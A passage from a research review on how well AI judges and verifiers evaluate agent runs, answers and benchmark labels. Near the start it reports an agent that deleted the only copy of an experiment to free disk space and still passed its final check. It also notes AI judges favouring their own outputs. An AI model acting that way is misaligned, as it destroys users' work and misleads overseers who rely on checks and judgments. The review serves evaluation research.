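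The first wrong step is even harder to find in longer runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies software, command-line and science tasks. As in mathematics, a run can contain a bad step and still produce a good result. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and still passed the final check. The paper's benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 runs averaging 31 steps, with a maximum of 200.

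Six frontier judges identified the exact first wrong step in 7% to 27% of the flawed software runs, 23% to 32% of the flawed command-line runs, and 37% to 63% of the much shorter flawed science runs. Picking a step at random in a software run would be right about 4% of the time, so the judges have some skill. They also often missed by only a few steps. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raised GPT-5.5's rate on software from 22% to 49%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were grading software and command-line runs by older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so outdated judges don't explain the low rates.

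Rahman and colleagues find that judges can tell that a run is flawed much more easily than they can say where. Their evidence for the first ability is weak, because the judges' ordinary F1 scores are barely higher than a judge would get by flagging every run. The top score on command-line runs was 88%, and flagging everything would score 86% because three-quarters of those runs are flawed. On software runs, the best judge scored 70%, and flagging everything would score 68%. The share of flawed runs caught and the share of sound runs accepted are more informative. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs but accepted only about 45% of the sound ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% and accepted about 83%.

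Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a verifier with four billion parameters, on labeled software and command-line runs. Scout first learned to imitate explanations that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for the labels. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for verdicts that matched the labels. For a flawed run, the main part of the reward is the share of correct steps Scout accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps it catches. Approving every step therefore earns nothing on this part, as with balanced F1.

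Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes more accurately than the frontier judges, but the scores they tabulate for it measure how well it chooses among finished runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the success rate was 90.2% when Scout chose the run and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% in a single attempt. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 78.0% when Scout chose and 77.4% when Gemini 3 Flash did.

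Scout leads by about five tasks in the first comparison and three in the second. This lead is also weak evidence of how well it finds mistakes, since the reward models that Gadetsky and colleagues compared chose answers about equally well despite very different ProcessBench scores.

Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a small trained model can locate errors in agent runs. Their 14-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics, found the earliest error in 54% of runs in another test, Agent Error Bench. GPT-4.1 found it in 28% of runs when prompted directly and in 45% as part of a debugging procedure. But GPT-4.1 was among the weakest verifiers on Hard2Verify, so beating it doesn't show that the small model would outperform the best judges of 2026.

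## Judging source-based answers, long documents and agent runs

A judge cannot check a summary, a research report or a plan for using software tools against a short correct answer. In benchmarks for such outputs, people, or rules that people wrote, define what counts as good. A judge can therefore get a low benchmark score because it misunderstood the material or because it applied a different standard from the one used to produce the labels.

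### Answers that must fit the supplied documents

Many chatbots answer questions from documents that a search system retrieves. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested judges on such answers and on summaries. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 response pairs, each with a source text. Under its instructions, if the documents don't contain the answer, the judge should prefer the response that declines to answer. The judge should compare two substantive responses first on faithfulness to the source, then on completeness, then on concision.

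Some labels come from people who rated the responses for earlier datasets. For other pairs, a language model wrote a response with deliberate flaws, such as invented facts or needless quotations.

As on JudgeBench, the judge has to pick the better answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best of the 20 models, with 55.3%. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell which answer was better, that score implies it could tell on about 40% of the pairs. The table compares o1 with two models trained as judges.

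| What the judge should prefer | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer, when the documents contain it | 96.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| A refusal, when they don't | 48.4% | 32.4% | 11.2% |
| The more faithful answer / summary | 84.4% / 59.2% | 60.8% / 54.8% | 48.0% / 47.6% |
| The more complete answer / summary | 48.4% / 63.7% | 40.8% / 53.4% | 36.8% / 41.4% |
| The more concise answer / summary | 15.3% / 27.0% | 44.7% / 36.1% | 21.6% / 27.9% |

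Skywork's judge mostly prefers answering over refusing, whatever the documents contain. In the comparisons that test conciseness, the better responses average 116 tokens and the worse ones 281. On these, o1 scores below the guessing level, which suggests that it consistently favors the longer response.

After correcting for guessing, o1 is slightly better at finding the more faithful summary than MiniCheck, a small model that only detects unsupported claims. MiniCheck's raw score of 70.4% is higher than o1's, but MiniCheck, like a reward model, would get 50% by guessing, which is more than o1 would.

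*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports later results on the same pairs. Most of the open-weight models and reward models score only slightly above chance, which is 50% in its version of the test. They also tend to prefer an answer to a refusal, but many favor shorter responses, whereas o1 favors longer ones. Fine-tuning helped in most categories, but the training data included ContextualJudgeBench material, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of source-based answers.

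A standard measure of faithfulness can penalize faithful answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used RAGAS, an automatic tool for scoring source-based answers, on 20 hand-labeled responses to questions that the documents only partly covered. RAGAS flagged something unsupported in all 20, including the five labeled clean, because it counts even "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. The pilot's results also depended on the choice of judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced a smaller Claude Haiku model as the judge of the same responses, the rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 for a Llama model's. Haiku may have been lenient, especially towards itself, but some of the extra claims Sonnet flagged could be false alarms.

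### Reports of thousands of words

The responses in ContextualJudgeBench average 107 tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on outputs that average about 9,250 tokens. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews, labelled by expert annotators. Eight judge configurations, each tested with and without a rubric or reference material, averaged 56.4%. Qwen3-Max with a reference scored highest, at 67.4%.

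Chen and colleagues compare these scores with a guessing level of 50%, but that is too high for some of the tasks. A judge is marked wrong if it gives two reports the same mark when the experts did not, or if the input is too long for it. These rules may help explain why GPT-5.2 scored only 20% when judging the content of scientific surveys with a rubric.

On the datasets that have references, providing them raised the average from about 53% to 59%. Roughly three-quarters of that gain came from a single dataset, in which the judge only has to decide whether a final answer is correct.

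A long report can also look thorough without answering the question. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. *MLCR v1.1*, a benchmark on long medical records from the company Wisedocs, describes a similar weakness in newer judges. Claude Opus 4.8 often passed answers whose overall story was right even when individual claims were wrong. Wisedocs therefore told judges to check each date, visit number and conclusion against the source.

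LRBench tests judges on the reasoning as well as the final response. For *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 100,000 medical, legal and academic-review items, labelled for violations of six principles, such as logical correctness and consistency with the facts. They argue that human annotators can miss subtle flaws in long chains of reasoning. Leading judges had trouble with such flaws, and a judge trained to search over several turns consistently outperformed single-turn judges.

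### Plans for using tools

An agent's plan for using tools is short and structured, so a program can compare it with a known solution. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,808 generated workflows, each with a user's request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference solution of two to five tool calls. Five generators planned the calls, and six judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request they covered. Unlike the step-level agent tests, this benchmark covers only the plan, not its execution.

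The labels come from a program that scores the same four aspects by comparing the plan with the reference. If the program gives an aspect the score $p$ and the judge gives it $\ell$, their agreement is

$$1 - |p - \ell|,$$

and a judge's "alignment" is the average of these values. On hard requests, without the reference, Verma and colleagues report that all six judges fall into a band of 77% to 82%, whatever their size. They describe this as a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome.

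The paper puts random guessing at 50%, but a judge that awards full marks for everything does much better. Its agreement on each aspect is $p$, so its alignment equals the generator's average score. The table shows this comparison for the hard requests.

| Generator | Full marks for everything | Six judges without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
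| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |

On plans from the most accurate generator, the judges did no better than a judge that approves everything. On plans from the other generators, they did one to eight points better. The shared "ceiling" therefore largely reflects how good the plans were and how readily the judges approved them.

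The prompt encouraged this by telling judges to start from full marks when they had no reference. Starting from half marks raised alignment by about four to six points for the two weakest open-weight generators, but by no more than one point for the other three. Verma and colleagues conclude that task difficulty is the main limit for capable generators. Part of that difficulty may be ambiguity, because they made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the same reference solution. In a sample they checked, GPT-5.4 judged that the reference still fitted 78% of the hard requests, while two other models judged that it fitted nearly all of them.

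The program can also be too strict. In one workflow, two independent calculations had to come before a third step. The generator swapped the two calculations, which didn't affect the result. The judge gave it full marks, but the program gave it 0.33 for order.

Without the reference, pairs of judges gave identical verdicts 92.6% of the time, compared with 79.1% when they had it. Judges that give full marks to almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa without the reference was 0.56, which implies that the judges would agree about 83% of the time by chance. The agreement beyond that shows that they respond to some of the same features of the plans, though some of it could come from shared mistakes. Pooling all six judges gave an alignment of 79.5% on hard requests, no better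 than the best single judge. The same correction matters when researchers compare judges with human labels. Norman and colleagues (2026) found that for all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench, simple agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa.

Showing judges the reference helped some and hurt others. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, averaged over all requests. Gemini's loss was mainly on the order of calls, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges penalize any departure from the reference order. But the scoring program does too, and in one of their examples Gemini became too lenient, giving full marks for order to a plan missing its last step. When they replaced the reference with one from another workflow, Gemini's alignment on hard requests to one generator didn't change. Its verdicts seem to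 depend more on whether it sees a reference than on what the reference contains.

### Human drafts and AI drafts

AI judges can also share a preference that experts don't have. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 expert judgments on literature reviews of AI topics. Experts compared two anonymous drafts on a subject they knew, rating coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. When experts picked a winner on overall usefulness between an AI draft and a human one, they chose the AI draft only 23% of the time. Human drafts ranked first on all five criteria.

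The researchers then had the open-weight model Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons. It ranked GPT-5.2 first and human drafts eighth out of ten for overall usefulness. It agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time, with half credit whenever the experts chose neither draft. It agreed with another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, 74.7% of the time.

Almost all of Qwen's disagreement with the experts is about the human drafts. In the published ratings, the rank correlation between Qwen's order and the experts' is 0.64 for all ten sources and 0.97 for the nine AI systems alone. (The paper reports 0.47.) A developer who used this judge to compare AI systems with each other would get nearly the same ranking as the experts, but one who used it to compare those systems with people would wrongly conclude that most of the systems write better reviews.

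Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a bias towards fluent, model-like prose. That is plausible, but the drafts also differ in content, and experts could look up the cited papers while the judge saw only the text. Having a model rewrite the human drafts without changing their content would better test whether style is the cause.

A judge's preference for its own outputs is hard to isolate too. *K-Bench* (2026) had three models judge 1,602 runs of agents on real scientific requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs 2.84 points above those of other models, while the other two judges put the difference at 2.01. GPT-5.6 Sol generally gave lower scores than the other judges, by 0.21 points on its own runs, 0.43 on those of a slightly weaker relative and about one point on other models' runs. This pattern could reflect self-preference, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the strongest agents,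 and a judge that marks weak work more harshly would also produce it.

### Which failures would better models remove?

Missing knowledge explains some of the errors. A user in LongJudgeBench asked about Streamable HTTP, a technology that Anthropic had recently released, and received a long answer about an older kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max confused the two and scored the answer 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. Newer models will know about this technology but not about anything released after their own training, so judges will also need current sources. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), an explanation of the user's request consistently helped judges assess the safety of unfamiliar prompts. Irrelevant text made little difference to most judges, so the benefit probably came from the information itself.

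Length matters less consistently. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer in three datasets, but not in the other three. Xu and colleagues found that judges did worse with longer responses and, to a lesser extent, longer source texts. However, the longest responses in their benchmark are in the pairs that test conciseness, where judges had trouble for another reason. Better handling of long inputs would therefore remove only some of the errors.

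Unclear criteria are a separate problem, since even a more capable judge can't know which qualities a particular user values most. In LongJudgeBench, rubrics raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys from about 58% to 49%. On ContextualJudgeBench, naming only the relevant criterion helped most with refusals and conciseness, but the overall gain was small. So judges also fail to apply criteria they are given, a problem that better models could reduce.

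Judges already differ in how much they prefer AI drafts. With the same plain prompt, the rankings by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.47 for Qwen's. Adding relevant examples of expert verdicts and expert-written research suggestions raised these figures to 0.95, 0.98 and 0.79. Random examples raised Qwen's only to 0.63. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also reports that human-labeled examples substantially improve judges' detection of unsupported claims. The examples may teach a judge what experts value, or only how to recognize the kind of draft that experts chose before. In the second case, the judge could go wrong again when generators start to imitate that style.

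## Where the correct labels come from

A benchmark can show that an evaluator missed an error only if the error is already known. Benchmark developers therefore tend to leave out outputs that no one can yet judge, where it would matter most if evaluators had fallen behind. They take their labels from answer keys, automatic tests, proof checkers, outcomes that become known later, agreement among experts, and errors they plant themselves. Each source misses different cases and introduces different mistakes.

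### Answer keys

An answer key makes it easy to label any number of responses, but only for questions that someone has already answered, and the labels usually reflect only whether the final answer is correct. Developers also use answer keys to estimate the step labels for many process reward models. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that these estimates correlate poorly with human labels, regardless of the number of attempts or the capability of the generator.

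Answer keys also contain mistakes. Omni-MATH, one of the four sources of ProcessBench, has 4,428 olympiad-level problems. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, January 2026) presents a revised version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for checking against a final answer. Some of these ask for a proof or an estimate, and others depend on a picture. On 28 of the 61 problems with pictures, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. One AI grader marked all 28 replies wrong, and another marked 27 wrong.

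Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Two AI graders, Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, compared the models' answers with the key. The original benchmark's developers had trained Omni-Judge for this purpose.

| Generator | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
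| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini ranks first with one grader and third with the other. The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but its two scores are almost the same because most of those disagreements cancel out.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Fourteen came from flaws in the benchmark, 11 from wrong or incomplete reference answers and three from unclear problems. In the other cases, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. Omni-Judge and the other grader agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers, so the sample implies that Omni-Judge misgraded about 6.5% of all the answers, plus any that both got wrong.

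When the benchmark was at fault, GPT-5 mini, the newer grader, gave nine wrong verdicts and Omni-Judge gave five. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The answer key lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every valid pair. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to trust the key and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted it for mistaken reasons. A benchmark that took its labels from this key would count GPT-5 mini's verdict as correct.

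If the sample is typical, the disagreements reveal faults in about 1% of the problems. The true share is probably higher, because two graders given the same faulty reference answer will often both reject a correct answer. Ballon and colleagues didn't systematically revise the reference answers, partly because some problems had no established truth to check them against.

### Faulty keys and strong generators

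A few faulty keys do little harm while generators make many mistakes of their own. Suppose a generator answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, and the key is wrong for a share $e$ of them, so that a checker rejects even correct answers there. Among the rejected answers, the share that is actually correct is

$$\frac{p\,e}{(1-p) + p\,e}.$$

Suppose 3% of the answer keys are wrong. For a generator that is right 60% of the time, 4% of the rejected answers are then actually correct, and for one that is right 97% of the time, 49% are. If a benchmark used the rejected answers as its examples of errors, a perfect evaluator would appear to catch 96% of the first generator's errors and 51% of the second's. The evaluator would seem to fall far behind the better generator without having made a mistake.

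Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every attempt. The physicists found that the model was wrong on 12, the question or reference solution was faulty in 143, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had the same quantity written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

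Such a review can only raise the score, because the physicists didn't check answers that the graders had accepted. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, they removed 86 of 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Those percentages work out to about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the review and about 91 out of 116 after it, so the score rose because questions the model had been failing were removed. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the remaining ones may also be easier. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter, offers better evidence because the physicists reviewed every question and removed only one. They repaired 29 others, and accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

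The answers to new questions from leading specialists can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. In all but one of these cases, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

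Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for problems whose answers are easy to verify and hard to guess, which rules out most open-ended research. Some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a contributor's tool and the tested model made the same mistake, the model's answer would match the key and be marked correct, so a review of rejected answers would not reveal the error.

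### Tests, proof checkers and later outcomes

Automatic tests label a program by running it, so they can accept a solution that looks nothing like the reference. But they can also pass a program that fails on an input the tests don't cover, or reject a correct one over a detail the task never specified. Ansari and colleagues note that auditors have found further defects in software benchmarks even after experts had screened the tasks.

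A proof checker such as Lean can label proofs that are too long for anyone to read, but only if they are written in formal code. It can't directly confirm that an argument in ordinary English has a gap, because a failed attempt to translate the argument into Lean may just mean the translation was poor. Hard2Verify needed human annotators for this reason.

Some outputs, such as forecasts and research proposals, get a label only when the results come in. Outcomes can settle questions that no expert can answer today, but only for suggestions that someone tries. A single outcome is also weak evidence of the quality of the judgment behind it. Events that a forecaster rightly gives a 70% chance will still fail to happen about three times in ten. A benchmark based on outcomes would therefore need many cases to distinguish good evaluators from lucky ones.

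### Expert agreement in ProcessBench

An answer key doesn't show where a new solution first goes wrong, so Zheng and colleagues had ProcessBench labeled by people with doctoral-level training in mathematics who had passed a qualifying exam. Even these annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions but told them to check every step anyway. The labels thus depend on reference solutions as well as experts, and the evaluators being tested don't get those solutions.

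Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them, until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five agreed. Disagreement was more common on harder problems. Among the flawed solutions kept in the benchmark, the first three annotators had agreed on 67% for grade-school problems but only 48% for Omni-MATH problems. For error-free solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%.

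Zheng and colleagues also discarded solutions in which the annotators found no error but the final answer differed from the answer key. These were fewer than 1% of cases, mostly olympiad-level problems. The rule removes solutions with errors that every annotator missed, but it also removes correct solutions when the answer key is wrong.

Discarding solutions can raise evaluators' scores. Suppose half of the solutions are easy to label and half are hard. An annotator is right 90% of the time on an easy solution and 50% of the time on a hard one, and annotators who are wrong all name different steps. At least three of the five annotators will then be right on 99% of the easy solutions and 50% of the hard ones. The rule discards about a quarter of all solutions, so hard ones make up a third of the benchmark instead of half. An evaluator that is right on 90% of the easy solutions and 50% of the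 hard ones has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 77% on the benchmark.

The same inflation affects every evaluator that does poorly on the solutions that annotators disagree about. Most evaluators probably do, since nearly all the ones Zheng and colleagues tested scored lower on the olympiad-level sets, where annotators disagreed more. But some of the discarded solutions may have no step that is clearly the first wrong one, and removing those makes the benchmark more accurate. If an evaluator is right on 80% of the remaining solutions, its accuracy on the original set could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, because the missing 30% have no labels.

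Expert labels also limit how good an evaluator can appear. If three annotators overlook the same error, an evaluator that catches it is marked wrong, so the benchmark can't show when an evaluator has become better than the annotators.

### Planted errors

Developers who plant an error know where it is without asking experts to agree. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeReva, a benchmark built this way with 2,092 response pairs on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. GPT-4o took a known correct answer, usually expanded it into a short explanation, and then wrote a version with one flaw. The flaw was an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an exaggerated claim or a missing condition. GPT-4o also rated each flaw's subtlety from one to five and rewrote those rated below four up to three times.

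This control over the pairs lets Li and colleagues measure a judge's accuracy separately for each type of error and each change in presentation. GPT-4o chose correctly both before and after a change of style on 90% of pairs, but on only 62% when the change was to pad the flawed answer to about twice its length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% with the change of style and 93% with the padding.

A judge might find errors easier to spot if it wrote them itself. Li and colleagues looked for this bias in two ways. First, they compared GPT-4o with the other judges, and it ranked sixth out of seven. This is weak evidence against the bias, because GPT-4o was older than most of the others and might have done even worse without an advantage.

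In the second, more informative test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers for 200 of the items, following the same instructions. Averaged over five measures, GPT-4o's accuracy was 24 points lower on Claude's errors than on its own. But accuracy also fell by 25 points for Llama-3.3-70B, which had written neither set, so GPT-4o seems to have gained little from judging its own errors. Claude's accuracy fell by only 10 points, the least of the seven judges, although it was now judging its own errors. An earlier Claude model had done much worse on its own pairs in JudgeBench, but the researchers had picked questions that it couldn't answer reliably, whereas in JudgeReva the model that plants the error starts from a correct answer.

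The replication also showed that a judge's score depends heavily on which model planted the errors. GPT-4o rated the two sets of flaws as almost equally subtle, at 3.82 and 3.88, yet the judges were 22 to 40 points worse at catching Claude's invented facts. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same on every measure except missing conditions, so planted errors can still help to compare judges. JudgeReva has no errors written by people, and planted errors are limited to those the planter can devise.

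Making planted errors harder to spot can also make the correct labels less certain. For a set of 139 difficult pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each correct answer and some true statements to each flawed one. On the 30 pairs with a missing condition, five of the seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, scored between 33% and 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The extra detail may have misled these judges, but it is also less obvious which answer is better when both have flaws.

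### AI models as checkers of labels

Human checking is slow and expensive, so developers might ask AI models to find the faulty labels. Tang and Qu tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026), using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of which is labeled acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 of the pairs, no more than half of the people chose the sentence labeled acceptable. Three AI models, asked to pick the more natural sentence, caught between 9% and 20% of these doubtful labels, while a single human judge caught 47%.

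The AI models still agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of all pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But a checker that approved every label would have agreed with the majority about as often, because the majority supported 329 of the 348 labels.

Asking the models to rate each sentence separately raised the share of doubtful labels they caught to between 38% and 52%. On a larger Quebec French set with 112 doubtful labels, this method caught 68% to 75%, compared with 50% for one person, but it also flagged many more good pairs. The English percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 19 doubtful labels. An unpopular label isn't always a mistake, since speakers of different dialects may disagree.

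The good pairs that the AI models flagged tended to be harder for other models. Ten small language models were 18.9 points less accurate on the good pairs flagged by the main AI checker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, than on the good pairs it accepted. Deleting every flagged pair raised the small models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Tang and Qu found smaller effects on a Dutch set, of 13.4 and 1.6 points. Pairs flagged by a single person were also harder for the models, but by less. Filtering a benchmark of evaluators this way could remove valid cases that AI models get wrong and make evaluators look better than they are.

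The result may not fully apply to mathematics or physics, where a calculation can prove an expert wrong, as Astra's did. Native speakers' preferences, by contrast, largely determine which sentences are acceptable. But in all these fields, a model that disagrees with a label may have found a faulty label or failed on a valid, difficult item. Tang and Qu therefore recommend that developers send flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them.

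## Human baselines and AI-assisted critique

A low benchmark score could mean that an evaluator is weak or that the task is hard for everyone. Researchers can tell which by giving the same items to people and using their score as a human baseline. How to interpret the baseline depends on who judges, under what conditions, and whether the researchers measure accuracy or only agreement.

### Conditions of a human baseline

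In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers with no special skill in fact-checking to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The workers could search the web and took about two and a half minutes per sentence. More careful human raters had already labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and individual workers' verdicts matched these labels 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of the five or six workers who saw each sentence matched 80.6% of the time. In a later round, after the same pool of workers had gained practice, individuals scored 82.7%. An AI fact-checker scored 87.7%, which was 12.6, 7.1 or 5 points higher than people, depending on the human baseline.

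In other studies, people judged under very different conditions. The programmers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. The doctors in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) typically took about two minutes to compare two answers to a medical question. A human score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state who judged, how long they had, which tools they used and whether they saw a reference solution.

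A human baseline requires people other than the labelers to judge the finished items under the same conditions as the AI. Expert labeling doesn't provide this. If the labels come from the experts' own verdicts, scoring the experts against them mostly measures whether they agree with themselves. ProcessBench's annotators also had reference solutions, so they aren't a fair baseline for AI evaluators working without those solutions.

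### Agreement and accuracy

When there is no answer key, researchers often check whether an AI judge agrees with experts as much as the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) did this with research reports that an AI system had written after running its own experiments. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise and assigned five to compare each of ten pairs of reports. The AI judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Because there were only ten pairs, the confidence interval for the 68% figure is wide, from 54% to 80%.

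A judge can get such a result just by following the consensus. If each expert has a 70% chance of preferring the more popular report in a pair, two experts will agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). A judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with each expert 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. That is good evidence that it shares the experts' typical preferences, but the majority could still be wrong about which report is better.

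*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, found that an AI judge agreed with experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Two experts and several AI judges marked which rubric criteria the responses to 101 tasks had met. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.59 between the experts and 0.60 between the experts and OpenAI's o4-mini. They all used the same expert-written rubric, so the result covers only applying criteria, not choosing them.

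Judges that agree with experts equally often aren't necessarily equally accurate. Suppose two experts each mark 90% of yes-or-no criteria correctly and make independent mistakes. They agree with each other 82% of the time, and a perfect judge agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that makes every mistake either expert makes is right only 81% of the time, but it agrees with each of them 91% of the time, slightly more often than the perfect judge does.

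The same problem arises when AI judges agree with people unusually well. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 AI judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers, and all of them could see the reference answer. Pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80. Han and colleagues called four AI judges "super-consistent" because they agreed with people so closely, which they say could mean that the judges are more reliable or that they oversimplify complex cases. Mixtral-8x22B, an older open-weight model that had also written some of the answers, had the highest kappa, 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer and generally stronger model, had 0.77.

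Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues had 149 doctors compare answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the medical tool OpenEvidence, with each doctor judging questions from their own specialty. The three general models then judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. Their average rank correlation with the doctors ranged from −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favored its own answers, to 0.47 for Gemini. (With four systems, swapping two neighbors changes this correlation by 0.33.)

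Feng and colleagues treat the doctors' verdicts as the gold standard, but where the AI judges and the doctors disagree, either could be wrong. Two doctors judging the same pair agreed about 75% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.38, depending on which quality they were rating. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, which suggests that length may have swayed the doctors. OpenEvidence supplied the medical questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it.

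### AI critiques as help for people

Experiments with planted flaws avoid this ambiguity. An early example is *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI. The researchers trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. They then asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some people worked alone, and others saw eight critiques by the best model, which they could adopt or edit.

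People helped by AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. To check that they weren't just accepting bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues also used summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged about the same share of each group's critiques valid, 73% without help and 71% with it.

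The help also made people's overall verdicts harsher. People working alone criticized 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticized 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. But the task wasn't very hard for people, and most of the extra flaws were minor, so the experiment gives little indication of how much critiques would help people judge work they can barely follow.

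### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can't help people with a flaw it never mentions. The generator-discriminator-critique gap is a way to ask whether a model can tell that an answer is poor without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues defined three quantities, each of which measures the quality of a model's answers under a different way of choosing them:

- **G (generation)** is the average quality of a single answer.
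- **D (discrimination)** is the quality of the best of N answers according to the model's own estimate of how likely each one is to contain a flaw.
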